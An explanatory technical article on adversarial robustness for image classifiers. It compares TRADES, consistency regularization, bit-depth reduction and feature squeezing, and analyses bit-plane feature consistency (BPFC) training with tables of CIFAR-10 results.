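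In the TRADES paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust error of 52.96% under 20-step PGD, made up of 12.70 points of natural error and 40.26 points of boundary error. For TRADES, the figures were 43.39%, 15.08 and 28.31. TRADES therefore lost about 2.4 points of clean accuracy but reduced boundary error by about 12 points.

The two kinds of error can conflict. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a line divided into intervals of width ε, labelled alternately positive and negative. A classifier that follows the pattern makes no natural errors, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can always fool it. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

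TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. In the earlier cat example, where the attack swaps the logits for "cat" and "dog", it is about 1.35. If an attack instead added 1 to all ten logits, the probabilities would stay the same, so the KL divergence used by TRADES would be zero, whereas ALP's squared difference would be 10.

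An image contributes to boundary error only if the network classifies some allowed perturbed copy of it differently, so reducing the largest disagreement pushes the boundary away from the images. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for all data and classifiers. The proof assumes an exact maximum over all perturbations. They describe their algorithm for ten classes, which uses a 10-step attack, as heuristic. The theory is therefore a reason to use the loss, but it does not guarantee that the trained network is robust.

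The inner attack raises the KL divergence without using the label. Both the divergence and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so TRADES first adds tiny random noise to give the attack a direction to follow. The resulting penalty is close to the one in virtual adversarial training, but with an l-infinity budget and a much more thorough search.

The weight β sets the exchange rate between the two errors. Zhang and colleagues varied it for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

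| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, clean accuracy falls more for each point of robustness gained. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. The TRADES experiments used 6 for the larger network, which is still the usual choice. *SORA* (2026), which compares training methods, uses it for its TRADES baseline. Other researchers have reused the KL term. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, adds it to the loss that the training attack maximizes.

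### Why TRADES held up

With β at 6, the larger network kept 56.61% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% under 1,000. The released ALP model's accuracy had collapsed under a similar increase in steps. Croce and Hein later measured 53.08% for the larger network under AutoAttack. The black-box Square Attack alone left accuracy at 59.43%, higher than any of the gradient-based attacks did, as expected when gradients are not masked.

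The ALP and TRADES tests differed in much more than the loss, so they don't show that the KL divergence explains the better result of TRADES. ALP was tested on a thousand classes with a perturbation budget of 16, and TRADES on ten classes with a budget of 8. ALP did not collapse on CIFAR-10 either, where Mosbach and colleagues found that it did slightly better than adversarial training, even without a label loss on attacked images.

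The training attack is a more convincing explanation. TRADES searches for the perturbation that maximises the same disagreement it then penalises, without aiming for a particular class. For ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained with targeted attacks, each of which pushes an image towards a single class and may leave weaknesses towards hundreds of others. Engstrom and colleagues criticised both this choice and the label loss on clean images as departures from the min-max problem that adversarial training is meant to solve.

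But TRADES can fail in the same way as ALP. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, seven runs in ten showed signs of gradient masking, which they defined as accuracy under 10-step PGD at least 8 points above accuracy under Square Attack. One normal run scored 24.4% under PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. One unstable run scored higher under PGD, at 28.7%, but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

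In the unstable run that Li and colleagues followed closely, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes exceeded accuracy on clean ones. The network had apparently overfitted to TRADES's own attack, reaching weights at which that attack could no longer make the outputs disagree much. The gradient of the KL term spiked as this began, while the label loss gradient stayed fairly steady. Some runs recovered on their own. Li and colleagues could also trigger a recovery by adding noise to the images in ten batches, which raised average AutoAttack accuracy in the affected runs from 12.9% to 20.0%.

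A larger weight β made masking rarer. With batches of 256, all ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at β = 1 and none at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none at 3 or 6. The usual setting is therefore fairly safe, but TRADES results at low weights need to be checked with AutoAttack. These include the upper rows of the table above, which were tested only with PGD.

### Agreement between attacked copies

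In all these methods, the two inputs are a training image and a perturbed version of it. Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, compare two attacked images instead. They make two random variants of a training image, for example by cropping, flipping or changing its colours, and attack each one separately. The penalty is

$$\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat p(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\|\,\hat p(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big),$$

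where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the random changes and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ the perturbations. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric relative of KL: it averages the KL divergences of the two predictions from their midpoint. The hat means that the logits are divided by 0.5 before the softmax, which sharpens the rather unconfident predictions of adversarially trained networks.

The idea is based on the observation that attacks tend to push an image towards its most probable wrong class. Tack and colleagues found that 77.45% of successful attacks did so. The wrong prediction therefore carries information about the image, and two variants of the same image should be prone to the same mistake.

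Their target was robust overfitting. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images typically peaks partway through and then falls, even as the network keeps improving on its training images. One remedy is to save the network after every pass through the data and keep the best version. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an 18-layer network, at the end of training and at the best saved point:

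| Training | End of training | Best saved point |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 40.43% | 47.63% |
| With consistency | 48.57% | 49.05% |
| TRADES | 46.32% | 49.32% |
| With consistency | 47.68% | 49.01% |
| MART | 43.46% | 46.74% |
| With consistency | 48.91% | 48.95% |

The method almost eliminates the late decline. For standard adversarial training, it gains 8.1 points at the end of training but only 1.4 over the best saved version. For TRADES, the method makes the best saved version slightly worse. Someone who already saves the best version would therefore gain much less than someone who uses the final one.

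Most of the improvement also comes from the image changes rather than the agreement penalty. The baselines in the table used only cropping and flipping, while the consistency method used AutoAugment, a much more varied set of changes. Tack and colleagues tested the effect of adding AutoAugment and then the penalty to standard adversarial training. Accuracy under 100-step PGD at the end of training rose from 44.86% to 55.18% with AutoAugment alone and to 56.38% with both, so the penalty accounts for about a tenth of the total gain. They did not report AutoAttack figures for this comparison.

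The penalty's effect depends heavily on which outputs it compares. Encouraging agreement between two unattacked variants raised clean accuracy from 85.41% to 88.01% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.18% to 53.11%. Attacking only one of the two variants gave 53.20% under PGD. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) found that matching a network's output for an attacked image to an ensemble teacher's output for the clean image also improves robustness on test images.

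### What equal outputs leave free

In ResNet-18, the last hidden layer produces a vector $h$ of 512 features, and the logits are $Wh+b$. Two feature vectors give the same logits whenever

$$W(h-h')=0 .$$

With ten classes, this is ten equations in 512 unknowns, so $h'$ can differ from $h$ in at least 502 independent directions without changing the output. TRADES leaves one more direction free, because adding a constant to all the logits does not change the probabilities.

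Features can differ widely even when the outputs agree. Suppose a network has three features and two logits, and the logits depend only on the first two features. A clean image with features $(1,0,0)$ and an attacked copy with features $(1,0,3)$ have identical logits, so every output penalty is zero, but the cosine similarity between their features is only 0.32. Earlier layers can differ even more, because many different patterns of activation can lead to the same final features. Trained networks seem to show some of this variation, since the TRADES networks of Su and colleagues were robust even though their features were widely spread.

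If the outputs agreed everywhere within the budget, differences between the features would not matter, because the predicted class depends only on the outputs. Matching features therefore has to be justified on practical grounds, either that it guides training better or that agreement on the training images carries over better to new ones. Kannan and colleagues suggested trying it at the end of their paper, under the name "feature pairing". However, it shares the weakness that made ALP fail. A feature penalty on attacked copies is also measured only where the training attack stops, so a network can satisfy it by making that attack stop too soon.

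## Why not simply delete the low bits of the image?

If a defence runs no attack during training, the network cannot learn to make that attack stop too soon. The simplest such defence cleans the image and leaves the network unchanged. Perturbations within the budget are small, and a digital image stores small differences in its low bits, so a defender could delete those bits before passing the image to the network.

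### Bit planes and the carry problem

A colour value between 0 and 255 takes up eight binary digits. The value 120, for instance, is

$$120 = 0\cdot128+1\cdot64+1\cdot32+1\cdot16+1\cdot8+0\cdot4+0\cdot2+0\cdot1 = 01111000_2 .$$

A bit plane maps one of these digits across all the pixels of an image. Addepalli and colleagues number the planes from 7, which holds the 128s, down to 0, which holds the ones. The top three planes give a coarse but recognisable picture, and the other five add only fine detail.

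Subtracting 8 from 120 (01111000) gives 112 (01110000), which changes one digit, in plane 3. Adding 8 gives 128 (10000000), which changes the top five digits. Going from 127 to 128, the smallest possible change, flips all eight. A small perturbation can therefore change the highest planes, as Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge.

If the defender keeps three bits, eight levels remain, spaced 32 apart. A value of 110 becomes 96, and so does any value an attacker can reach from it with a budget of 8. But a value of 120 also becomes 96, and raising it to 128 makes the coarsened value 128, so a change of 8 grey levels becomes a change of 32. The table shows the effect of a budget of 8 if all 256 values are equally common. The last column gives the average shift an attacker can achieve by pushing every value in the same direction.

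| Bits kept | Values the attacker can alter | Size of each alteration | Average shift in a chosen direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | up to 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 100% | 8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 94% | 16 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 32 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 19% | 64 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6% | 128 | 4.0 |

Deleting the low bits means that fewer of an attacker's pixel changes survive, but those that do become larger, and the two effects nearly cancel. If a unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, an attacker can still shift that sum by almost nine-tenths as much when only three bits per pixel are kept. This estimate assumes evenly spread pixel values and a simple weighted sum, neither of which holds for real images and networks. Deletion works much better on handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are close to black or white and few values lie near the cut-off.

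### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used coarsening mainly to detect attacks. Their system runs the network on an image $x$ and on a simplified copy $x_{sq}$, and computes

$$s(x)=\|p(x)-p(x_{sq})\|_1 ,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The score runs from 0 to 2. If a network gives "dog" 90% and "cat" 10% for the original, but 20% and 80% for the simplified copy, the score is 1.4. A clean image should score low because its content survives simplification, whereas an adversarial example should score high because the simplification disrupts its perturbation.

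The best detector for CIFAR-10 took the highest score from three "squeezers": reduction to 5 bits, a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 window, and a filter that averages similar patches. Xu and colleagues set the alarm threshold using only clean images, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% of them. The detector caught 84.5% of successful adversarial examples from eleven attacks. The median filter caught 83.6% by itself, while the best bit-depth setting caught 44.6%.

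They also measured how well each squeezer restored the correct label when used only as a filter. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under the eleven attacks was 2.3% without a filter, 20.6% with 5 bits and 44.8% with 4 bits. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.8% to 94.6% with 5 bits and 93.1% with 4 bits.

Accuracy varied widely around this average. With 4 bits, the network classified 84% of images correctly under an optimisation-based attack by Carlini and Wagner, but only 29% under an iterative attack similar to PGD. The iterative attack changed each colour value by at most about 2 grey levels, a quarter of the usual budget. Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers suited only small perturbations, since the iterative attack and FGSM changed the image more in total than the Carlini and Wagner attack did. None of the eleven attacks was adapted to the filter.

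Xu and colleagues did not recommend a single squeezer as a defence, because an attacker facing a 1-bit filter can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person sees a uniform grey square, but the filter turns it into any black-and-white picture the attacker likes.

### Attacks that take the filter into account

He, Wei and colleagues attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of the defence in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). Rounding has no usable gradient, so they optimised the perturbation on the network without rounding and checked after each optimisation step whether the rounded image was also misclassified. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest perturbation that worked.

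Against 3-bit reduction on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image tested, leaving an accuracy of 0%. It had no fixed limit on perturbation size, so the size of the perturbations matters. The average Euclidean distortion was 0.945, compared with 0.214 for an undefended network. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values in an image, these are about 4.3 grey levels and 1 grey level. The filter forced the attacker to make larger changes, but they were still too faint to notice.

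The combined detector did no better. He and colleagues fooled it on every image with an average distortion of 0.601, less than the 0.945 they had needed for 3-bit reduction alone. Evading the detector generally requires the rounded copy to be misclassified too, so the 0.945 figure probably overstates the distortion an attacker needs to defeat 3-bit reduction. The attacked images also had a lower average detection score than the clean originals, 0.168 against 0.225.

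In the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues replied with experiments on handwritten digits. Their newer detector had a stricter threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076, and the untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of all of them. Many of the resulting images looked suspicious to a person. Clipping the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for digits, cut the success rate to 1%.

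Clipping a finished perturbation is a weak test, though, because an attacker who knew the limit would search within it from the start. The reply also left out CIFAR-10, where pixel values are near cut-offs much more often. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that existing attacks at stronger settings could evade the joint detector with little visible distortion.

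Choosing the cut-off between black and white at random around 0.5 helped to some extent. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%. The rate rose again to 46.5% when the attacker optimised against three cut-offs together, although the perturbations became even larger.

### Coarser inputs on larger images

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested 3-bit reduction on ImageNet along with four other transformations, including JPEG compression and a method that rebuilds the picture from patches of clean images. All five worked much better when the network had also been trained on transformed images, provided the attacker built the perturbations on a different network. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression were weak when the attacker could use the retrained network itself but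 didn't know about the transformation. Guo and colleagues put more trust in transformations that were both random and hard to differentiate.

Athalye and colleagues broke these defences too. They defeated bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression by ignoring the transformation when computing gradients, and for the random transformations they also averaged gradients over many random draws. The strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests, but their attack reduced this to 0% at the smallest perturbation size used in those tests. Athalye and colleagues didn't report a separate figure for bit-depth reduction.

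In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman et al. (2018) built the coarsening into the network's input format. They replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that records which of several evenly spaced thresholds it exceeds. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Changes too small to cross a threshold disappear, as they do in bit-depth reduction. Buckman et al. also wanted to stop the network from responding almost linearly to its input, a behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

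After adding adversarial training, Buckman et al. reported 79.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attack then known, up from a previous best of 50.00%. Adversarial examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy further, to 67%, which was already a sign of gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues kept the hard thresholds when running the network but replaced them with smooth ramps when computing gradients. With the usual budget of 8, the results were:

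| Network | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The 30% is well below the roughly 50% that ordinary adversarial training achieved in the same comparison. Thermometer encoding made the defence worse because the network was trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

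### Classifiers that read bit planes

Another approach keeps all the bits but gives them to the network separately. Liu and Zhou (2020), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Learning with Robust Auxiliary Classifiers*, combined an ordinary network with extra classifiers whose convolutions run over bit planes instead of the red, green and blue channels. A colour image has 24 bit planes, eight for each colour. If a perturbation flips only low-order bits, most of these planes stay unchanged, whereas in the usual format the same perturbation can disturb all three channels.

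On CIFAR-10, Liu and Zhou reported that average accuracy under attack rose from 8.72% to 85.99% with no loss of clean accuracy. This is far above the 53% that the larger TRADES network kept under AutoAttack, and the carry problem is a reason to doubt the result. An attacker who can change a pixel value from 120 to 128 flips its top five bits, so a classifier that reads the bit planes separately receives five large changes, while an ordinary classifier receives one small change.

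If the attacks were computed on the ordinary network alone, they ignored the extra classifiers and tested only whether an attack transfers from one classifier to another. The 85.99% is also an average. If four attacks each left 95% accuracy and a fifth left 50%, the average would be 86%, but a real attacker would choose the fifth. A convincing test would attack the network and the extra classifiers together, use a smooth approximation of the splitting into bits, and count an image as robust only if every attack on it failed.

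Researchers still use bit-depth reduction as a baseline. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares its defence with 3-bit reduction, JPEG compression and adversarial training. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) links compression to stronger attacks, although these filters are meant to weaken them.

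### From filter to training signal

Deleting the low bits changes the network's input but leaves the network as sensitive as before. If a small perturbation pushes a pixel value across a rounding boundary, rounding makes the perturbation larger. Much of the apparent protection comes from rounding's lack of a useful gradient, but attackers can approximate one.

Coarsened copies could be more useful during training. A consistency penalty like BPFC's changes the network's weights, so the defender can remove the rounding step before deployment. The deployed network then has no built-in obstacle to gradient-based attacks, which makes standard tests more informative. It also keeps the image's fine detail. The 4-bit filter of Xu and colleagues discarded that detail and lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

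The carry problem may help here. Suppose two images differ only at one pixel, which is 127 in the first and 128 in the second. If their coarsened copies keep three bits, the copies differ by 32 grey levels at that pixel. The network's outputs for the two originals should already be close, and the penalty pulls each output towards that of its own copy, so it also pulls the outputs of the two copies towards each other. Training therefore makes the network less sensitive to this jump, which an attacker could exploit in a filter.

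Training the network on coarse images is probably not enough, since Guo and colleagues found that bit-depth reduction was a weak defence even when the network was trained on such images. A consistency penalty also directly links the network's outputs for the original and coarse images. But rounding errors, like random noise, are not chosen by an attacker, and stability training, which used random noise, gave almost no protection. BPFC can work only if training with rounding errors helps in a way that training with random noise does not.

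## How does bit-plane feature consistency work?

In BPFC, Addepalli and colleagues make a new random coarse copy of an image each time it comes up in training, and penalise any difference between the network's logits for the copy and for the original.

### The analogy with vision

BPFC was inspired by human sight and is designed to teach networks to prioritise large features over fine detail. Its designers argue that people recognise a picture from its large features and use fine detail only to refine that first impression, so faint changes rarely mislead them. An ordinary network doesn't rank features this way, and a pattern in the faint detail can outweigh everything else in the picture.

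Part of their evidence comes from *Global and fine information coded by single neurons in the temporal visual cortex* (Sugase et al., 1999), a study of recordings from single neurons in macaques looking at geometric shapes, monkey faces and human faces. The earliest part of the neurons' response distinguished these three kinds of picture. Information about a face's identity or expression followed an average of 51 milliseconds later.

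The parallel is loose, because "global" information in that experiment means a broad category and "fine" information means an identity or an expression, and neither corresponds to the bits of a pixel value. A 3-bit photograph keeps its outlines sharp and loses mainly gradations of shade. More recent recordings also complicate the idea that the brain refines a first impression. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that face-selective neurons in macaques start with a general code suited to detecting faces, then switch to a different code suited to telling faces apart about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. In one brain area, 62% of the cells clearly reversed their tuning along the main dimensions of the general code. BPFC, by contrast, favours a network whose response hardly changes when the detail is added.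 The analogy is therefore a weak reason to expect BPFC to work, though the method can work even if the analogy is wrong.

### Making the coarse copy

Let $n$ be the number of bits in a colour value, normally 8, and $k$ the number of low bits to remove. Addepalli and colleagues apply four steps to every colour value $x$ in the image:

1. Pre-quantisation noise: add a random number $u$, drawn evenly from the range $-2^{k-2}$ to $2^{k-2}$.
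2. Quantisation: round the result down to a multiple of $2^k$.
3. Range shift: add $2^{k-1}$, which is half the distance between two multiples.
4. Clipping: move anything below 0 or above $2^n-1$ back to the nearest end of the range.

In one formula,

$$q(x)=\mathrm{clip}\left(2^k\left\lfloor\frac{x+u}{2^k}\right\rfloor+2^{k-1},\;0,\;2^n-1\right).$$

For CIFAR-10 they use $k=5$, so the noise lies between −8 and 8, the multiples are 32 apart and the shift is 16. A value of 100 first becomes some number between 92 and 108. With probability 0.25 that number is below 96, so it rounds down to 64 and shifts up to a coarse value of 80. Otherwise it rounds down to 96 and shifts up to 112.

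Without the range shift, the copy would be about 16 levels darker than the original on average. Clipping affects only pixels near black or white. For example, a black pixel becomes 0 or 16 with equal probability.

The noise reduces the carry problem. Without the noise, 127 would become 112 and 128 would become 144, a difference of 32 levels. With it, 127 becomes 144 in 44% of copies and 128 does in 50%, so the average coarse value rises by only 2 levels, from 126 to 128. Values from 104 to 120 always become 112 because they are too far from a cut-off for the noise to affect them.

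The coarse copy can differ from the original image by much more than the attack budget allows. Rounding and shifting can change a value by up to 16 levels and the noise by up to 8 more, for a total of 24, three times the usual budget of 8. For example, a value just above 88 can become 112, although the largest possible change for whole-number values is 23. Typical changes are smaller, about 10 levels if colour values are evenly spread. Over all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this adds up to a Euclidean distance of about 570 grey levels, compared with 443 for an attack that uses its full budget everywhere. The coarse copy is therefore usually further from the image than any permitted adversarial example, but its changes are not chosen to mislead the model.

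### The loss and its settings

For a batch of $M$ images, the loss is

$$L=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)+\lambda\,\big\|g(x_i)-g(q(x_i))\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

The first term, the usual cross-entropy on the full image, lets the network use fine detail where that improves accuracy. The second is the BPFC penalty, the squared distance between the two sets of logits. Training needs no gradient through the rounding because the rounding happens before the image enters the network.

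On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues train for 100 epochs, starting with $\lambda=1$ and multiplying it by 9 every 25 epochs, to 9, 81 and then 729. They find that starting low helps clean accuracy, and they choose a low value because the network's function is still fairly smooth early in training. At $\lambda=729$, if each of the ten logits differs by just 0.01 between the image and its copy, the squared distance is 0.001 and the penalty is 0.73. This equals the cross-entropy loss when the true class has a probability of 48%. Such a large weight also favours small logits, as ALP's penalty did, but the cross-entropy term limits this because small logits leave the true class with a low probability.

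Increasing $\lambda$ faster made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. Addepalli and colleagues chose a factor of 9 to match the clean accuracy of a network trained with PGD, though they thought that a factor of 15, which ends at $\lambda=3{,}375$, gave the best trade-off. On ImageNet they trained for 125 epochs, multiplying $\lambda$ by 9 at epochs 35 and 70 and by 20 at epoch 95, to reach 1,620.

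They also ran BPFC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Clean accuracy rises within a few epochs on both, so they kept $\lambda$ fixed. They removed more bits where the attack budget was larger:

| Dataset | Attack budget (grey levels) | Bits removed, $k$ | Noise | Largest change in the copy | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
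| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5 | ±8 | 24 | 1, 9, 81, 729 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25.5 | 6 | ±16 | 48 | 25 |
| MNIST | 76.5 | 7 | ±32 | 96 | 30 |

The largest change is $3\cdot2^{k-2}$, which is three times the budget on CIFAR-10 but only 1.25 times the budget on MNIST. The MNIST copies are also very noisy. Most of a digit image is pure black, and with $k=7$ each black pixel becomes 0 or 64 at random, regardless of its neighbours.

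### Training without an attack

The penalty compares an image only with its own coarse copy, so training uses no adversarial examples. This avoids the shortcut that undermined ALP. It also saves time, since BPFC passes one extra copy of each image through the network instead of running a multi-step attack. According to val-iisc's *Bit Plane Feature Consistency Regularizer*, the paper's code repository, adaptive attacks had broken earlier attempts to achieve robustness without adversarial examples in training.

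BPFC is "adversary-free" only in how it updates the network's weights. Addepalli and colleagues chose which network from the last 20 epochs to keep by measuring accuracy on 10,000 held-out training images that they had attacked with an iterative version of FGSM. They also needed an adversarially trained network as the reference for setting $\lambda$.

### Rounding errors or plain noise?

Stability training also compared each image with a randomly altered copy, and it gave almost no protection. Addepalli and colleagues argue that rounding errors are a better choice than random noise because they are correlated between neighbouring pixels, which makes them more like adversarial perturbations. For example, if every value in a 5-by-5 patch of sky is 100, rounding and shifting without noise changes them all to 112, so the average rises by 12. Independent noise between −8 and 8 mostly cancels out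 over the 25 pixels and typically moves the average by only 0.9.

The noise they add before quantisation removes part of this advantage. Some of the pixels in the patch now become 80, so the average rises by about 4 instead of 12. They accept this in return for softer cut-offs. Correlated errors are also a harder test only for some filters. The errors accumulate in a filter that adds up neighbouring pixels, but cancel in one that subtracts neighbours from each other, such as an edge detector.

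A version of BPFC trained with plain uniform noise between −8 and 8 instead of rounding was only slightly less robust. Rounding is therefore not the main source of BPFC's robustness, and stability training must fail for other reasons, such as the weight on the penalty or the way the penalty measures disagreement.

### The Lipschitz argument

Addepalli and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why BPFC should work. A network's local Lipschitz constant around an image is the most the network's logits can change per unit of change in the input, for inputs near that image. If the constant is small, no small perturbation can change the logits much.

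They begin with the average penalty and divide it by the squared distance between the image and its copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(x)-g(q(x))\big\|_2^2\quad\longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\big\|g(x)-g(q(x))\big\|_2^2}{\big\|x-q(x)\big\|_2^2}.$$

The denominator does not depend on the weights, and its average over the random noise is about the same for every image. The ratio on the right looks like a squared Lipschitz constant. The paper concludes that minimising the penalty is equivalent to minimising the network's local Lipschitz constant.

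This doesn't follow, because the ratio is an average over random copies and the Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all nearby inputs. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the ratio gives only a lower bound on the squared constant, and reducing it doesn't limit how large the constant can be. The constant is also much harder to compute than an average. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) relates it to the maximum size of the network's derivatives in the region, and proves strong limits on how well any efficient method can estimate Lipschitz constants for ReLU networks, a very common type. *Does Order Matter* (2026) points out that an upper bound on the constant would give a worst-case guarantee, but that tight bounds are difficult to compute for deep networks.

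### A test on a linear model

A linear classifier shows how large the gap can be. Let the score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ be positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". Coarsening adds an error $e$ to the image and shifts the score by $w\cdot e$. If the errors at different pixels are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared shift is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot e)^2\big]=\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2=\sigma^2\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

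An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight, as FGSM does, shifts the score by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}|w\cdot\delta|=\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|=\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The penalty therefore controls the l2 norm of the weights, while the attack exploits their l1 norm. For $d$ inputs, the two norms satisfy

$$\|w\|_2\le\|w\|_1\le\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2 ,$$

and for CIFAR-10 $\sqrt d=\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx55$. Compare a classifier that looks at a single colour value with one that spreads its weight evenly over all of them:

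| | One weight of 1 | 3,072 weights of 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 1 | 1 |
| l1 norm | 1 | 55 |
| Typical shift from coarsening | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Largest shift from an attack with a budget of 8 | 8 | 443 |

Both classifiers receive the same average BPFC penalty. If each gives a cat picture a score of 100, the attack cannot fool the first classifier but easily fools the second. A coarse copy of the picture would almost never reveal this difference.

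Most weight vectors are closer to the second case. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that the l1 norm of a weight vector with a random direction approaches $0.8\sqrt d$ times its l2 norm, or about 44 times for CIFAR-10. They proved that a classifier tolerates more random noise than adversarial noise by a factor of roughly this size, and extended the result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a worked example in which a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerates at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise.

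Franceschi and colleagues also tested coarsened images directly. They reduced 8,000 ImageNet pictures to fewer and fewer levels and recorded when an ordinary 19-layer network changed its answer. Most pictures kept their label even at 3 bits. Their formula for the coarsest step that a network can tolerate is approximately

$$\Delta\approx0.81\,\sqrt d\;r ,$$

where $r$ is the size of the smallest successful attack. For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, this is $45r$. A network could therefore keep its label with steps of 32 levels even though an attacker needed to change each value by only 0.7 of a level. Giving the same label to a coarse copy is thus very weak evidence of robustness. BPFC requires much closer agreement, since all ten logits have to match.

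*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes worst-case robustness from the proportion of random perturbations that leave the answer unchanged. BPFC's penalty trains for something closer to the second, which does not guarantee the first. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier with random noise of 0.25 added to or subtracted from every pixel. FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% of images, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Similarly, 100,000 random perturbations per image barely lowered the accuracy of BPFC's own networks, while PGD more than halved it.

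### How the penalty could still help

A smaller l2 norm does limit an attack on a linear model, since the l1 norm is at most 55 times as large. With the figures above, the largest shift under attack is 43 times the typical shift from coarsening. An image is safe if its score is more than 43 times that typical shift, and a heavy enough penalty could achieve this for many images. The model's weights would have to separate the classes while staying small, which favours broad differences in shape and colour over faint textures. This may be why BPFC needs a penalty weight in the hundreds on CIFAR-10.

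Something similar holds for a deep network as long as it behaves almost linearly between the image and its copy. The change in the logits is then about $Je$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every colour value. With independent errors, the average penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Je\|_2^2=\lambda\,\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}J_{ij}^2 .$$

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes an earlier method that penalises the size of the Jacobian directly. It estimates this size from random projections and, like BPFC, generates no adversarial examples.

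But the changes in BPFC's copies are large, often beyond the attack budget, and a deep network can be far from linear over that distance. Its logits may agree at nearly every copy and still change sharply in some direction between them. Random copies are very unlikely to reveal such a direction during training. For the linear classifier with equal weights, uniform noise within the budget would produce even a tenth of the attack's shift less than once in $10^{20}$ draws. Testing a BPFC network for such weak directions therefore requires an actual attack.

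## How robust are networks trained with bit-plane consistency?

Networks trained with BPFC do resist attacks, but less well than adversarially trained ones. Addepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods, then attacked each network with full access to its weights and the usual budget of 8. They also timed the training on a single graphics card:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Seconds per epoch |
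|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| BPFC | 82.4% | 50.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 69.4 |
| Regularised single-step | 82.3% | 55.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 127.2 |
| Standard adversarial | 82.7% | 54.6% | 47.4% | 47.0% | 257.8 |

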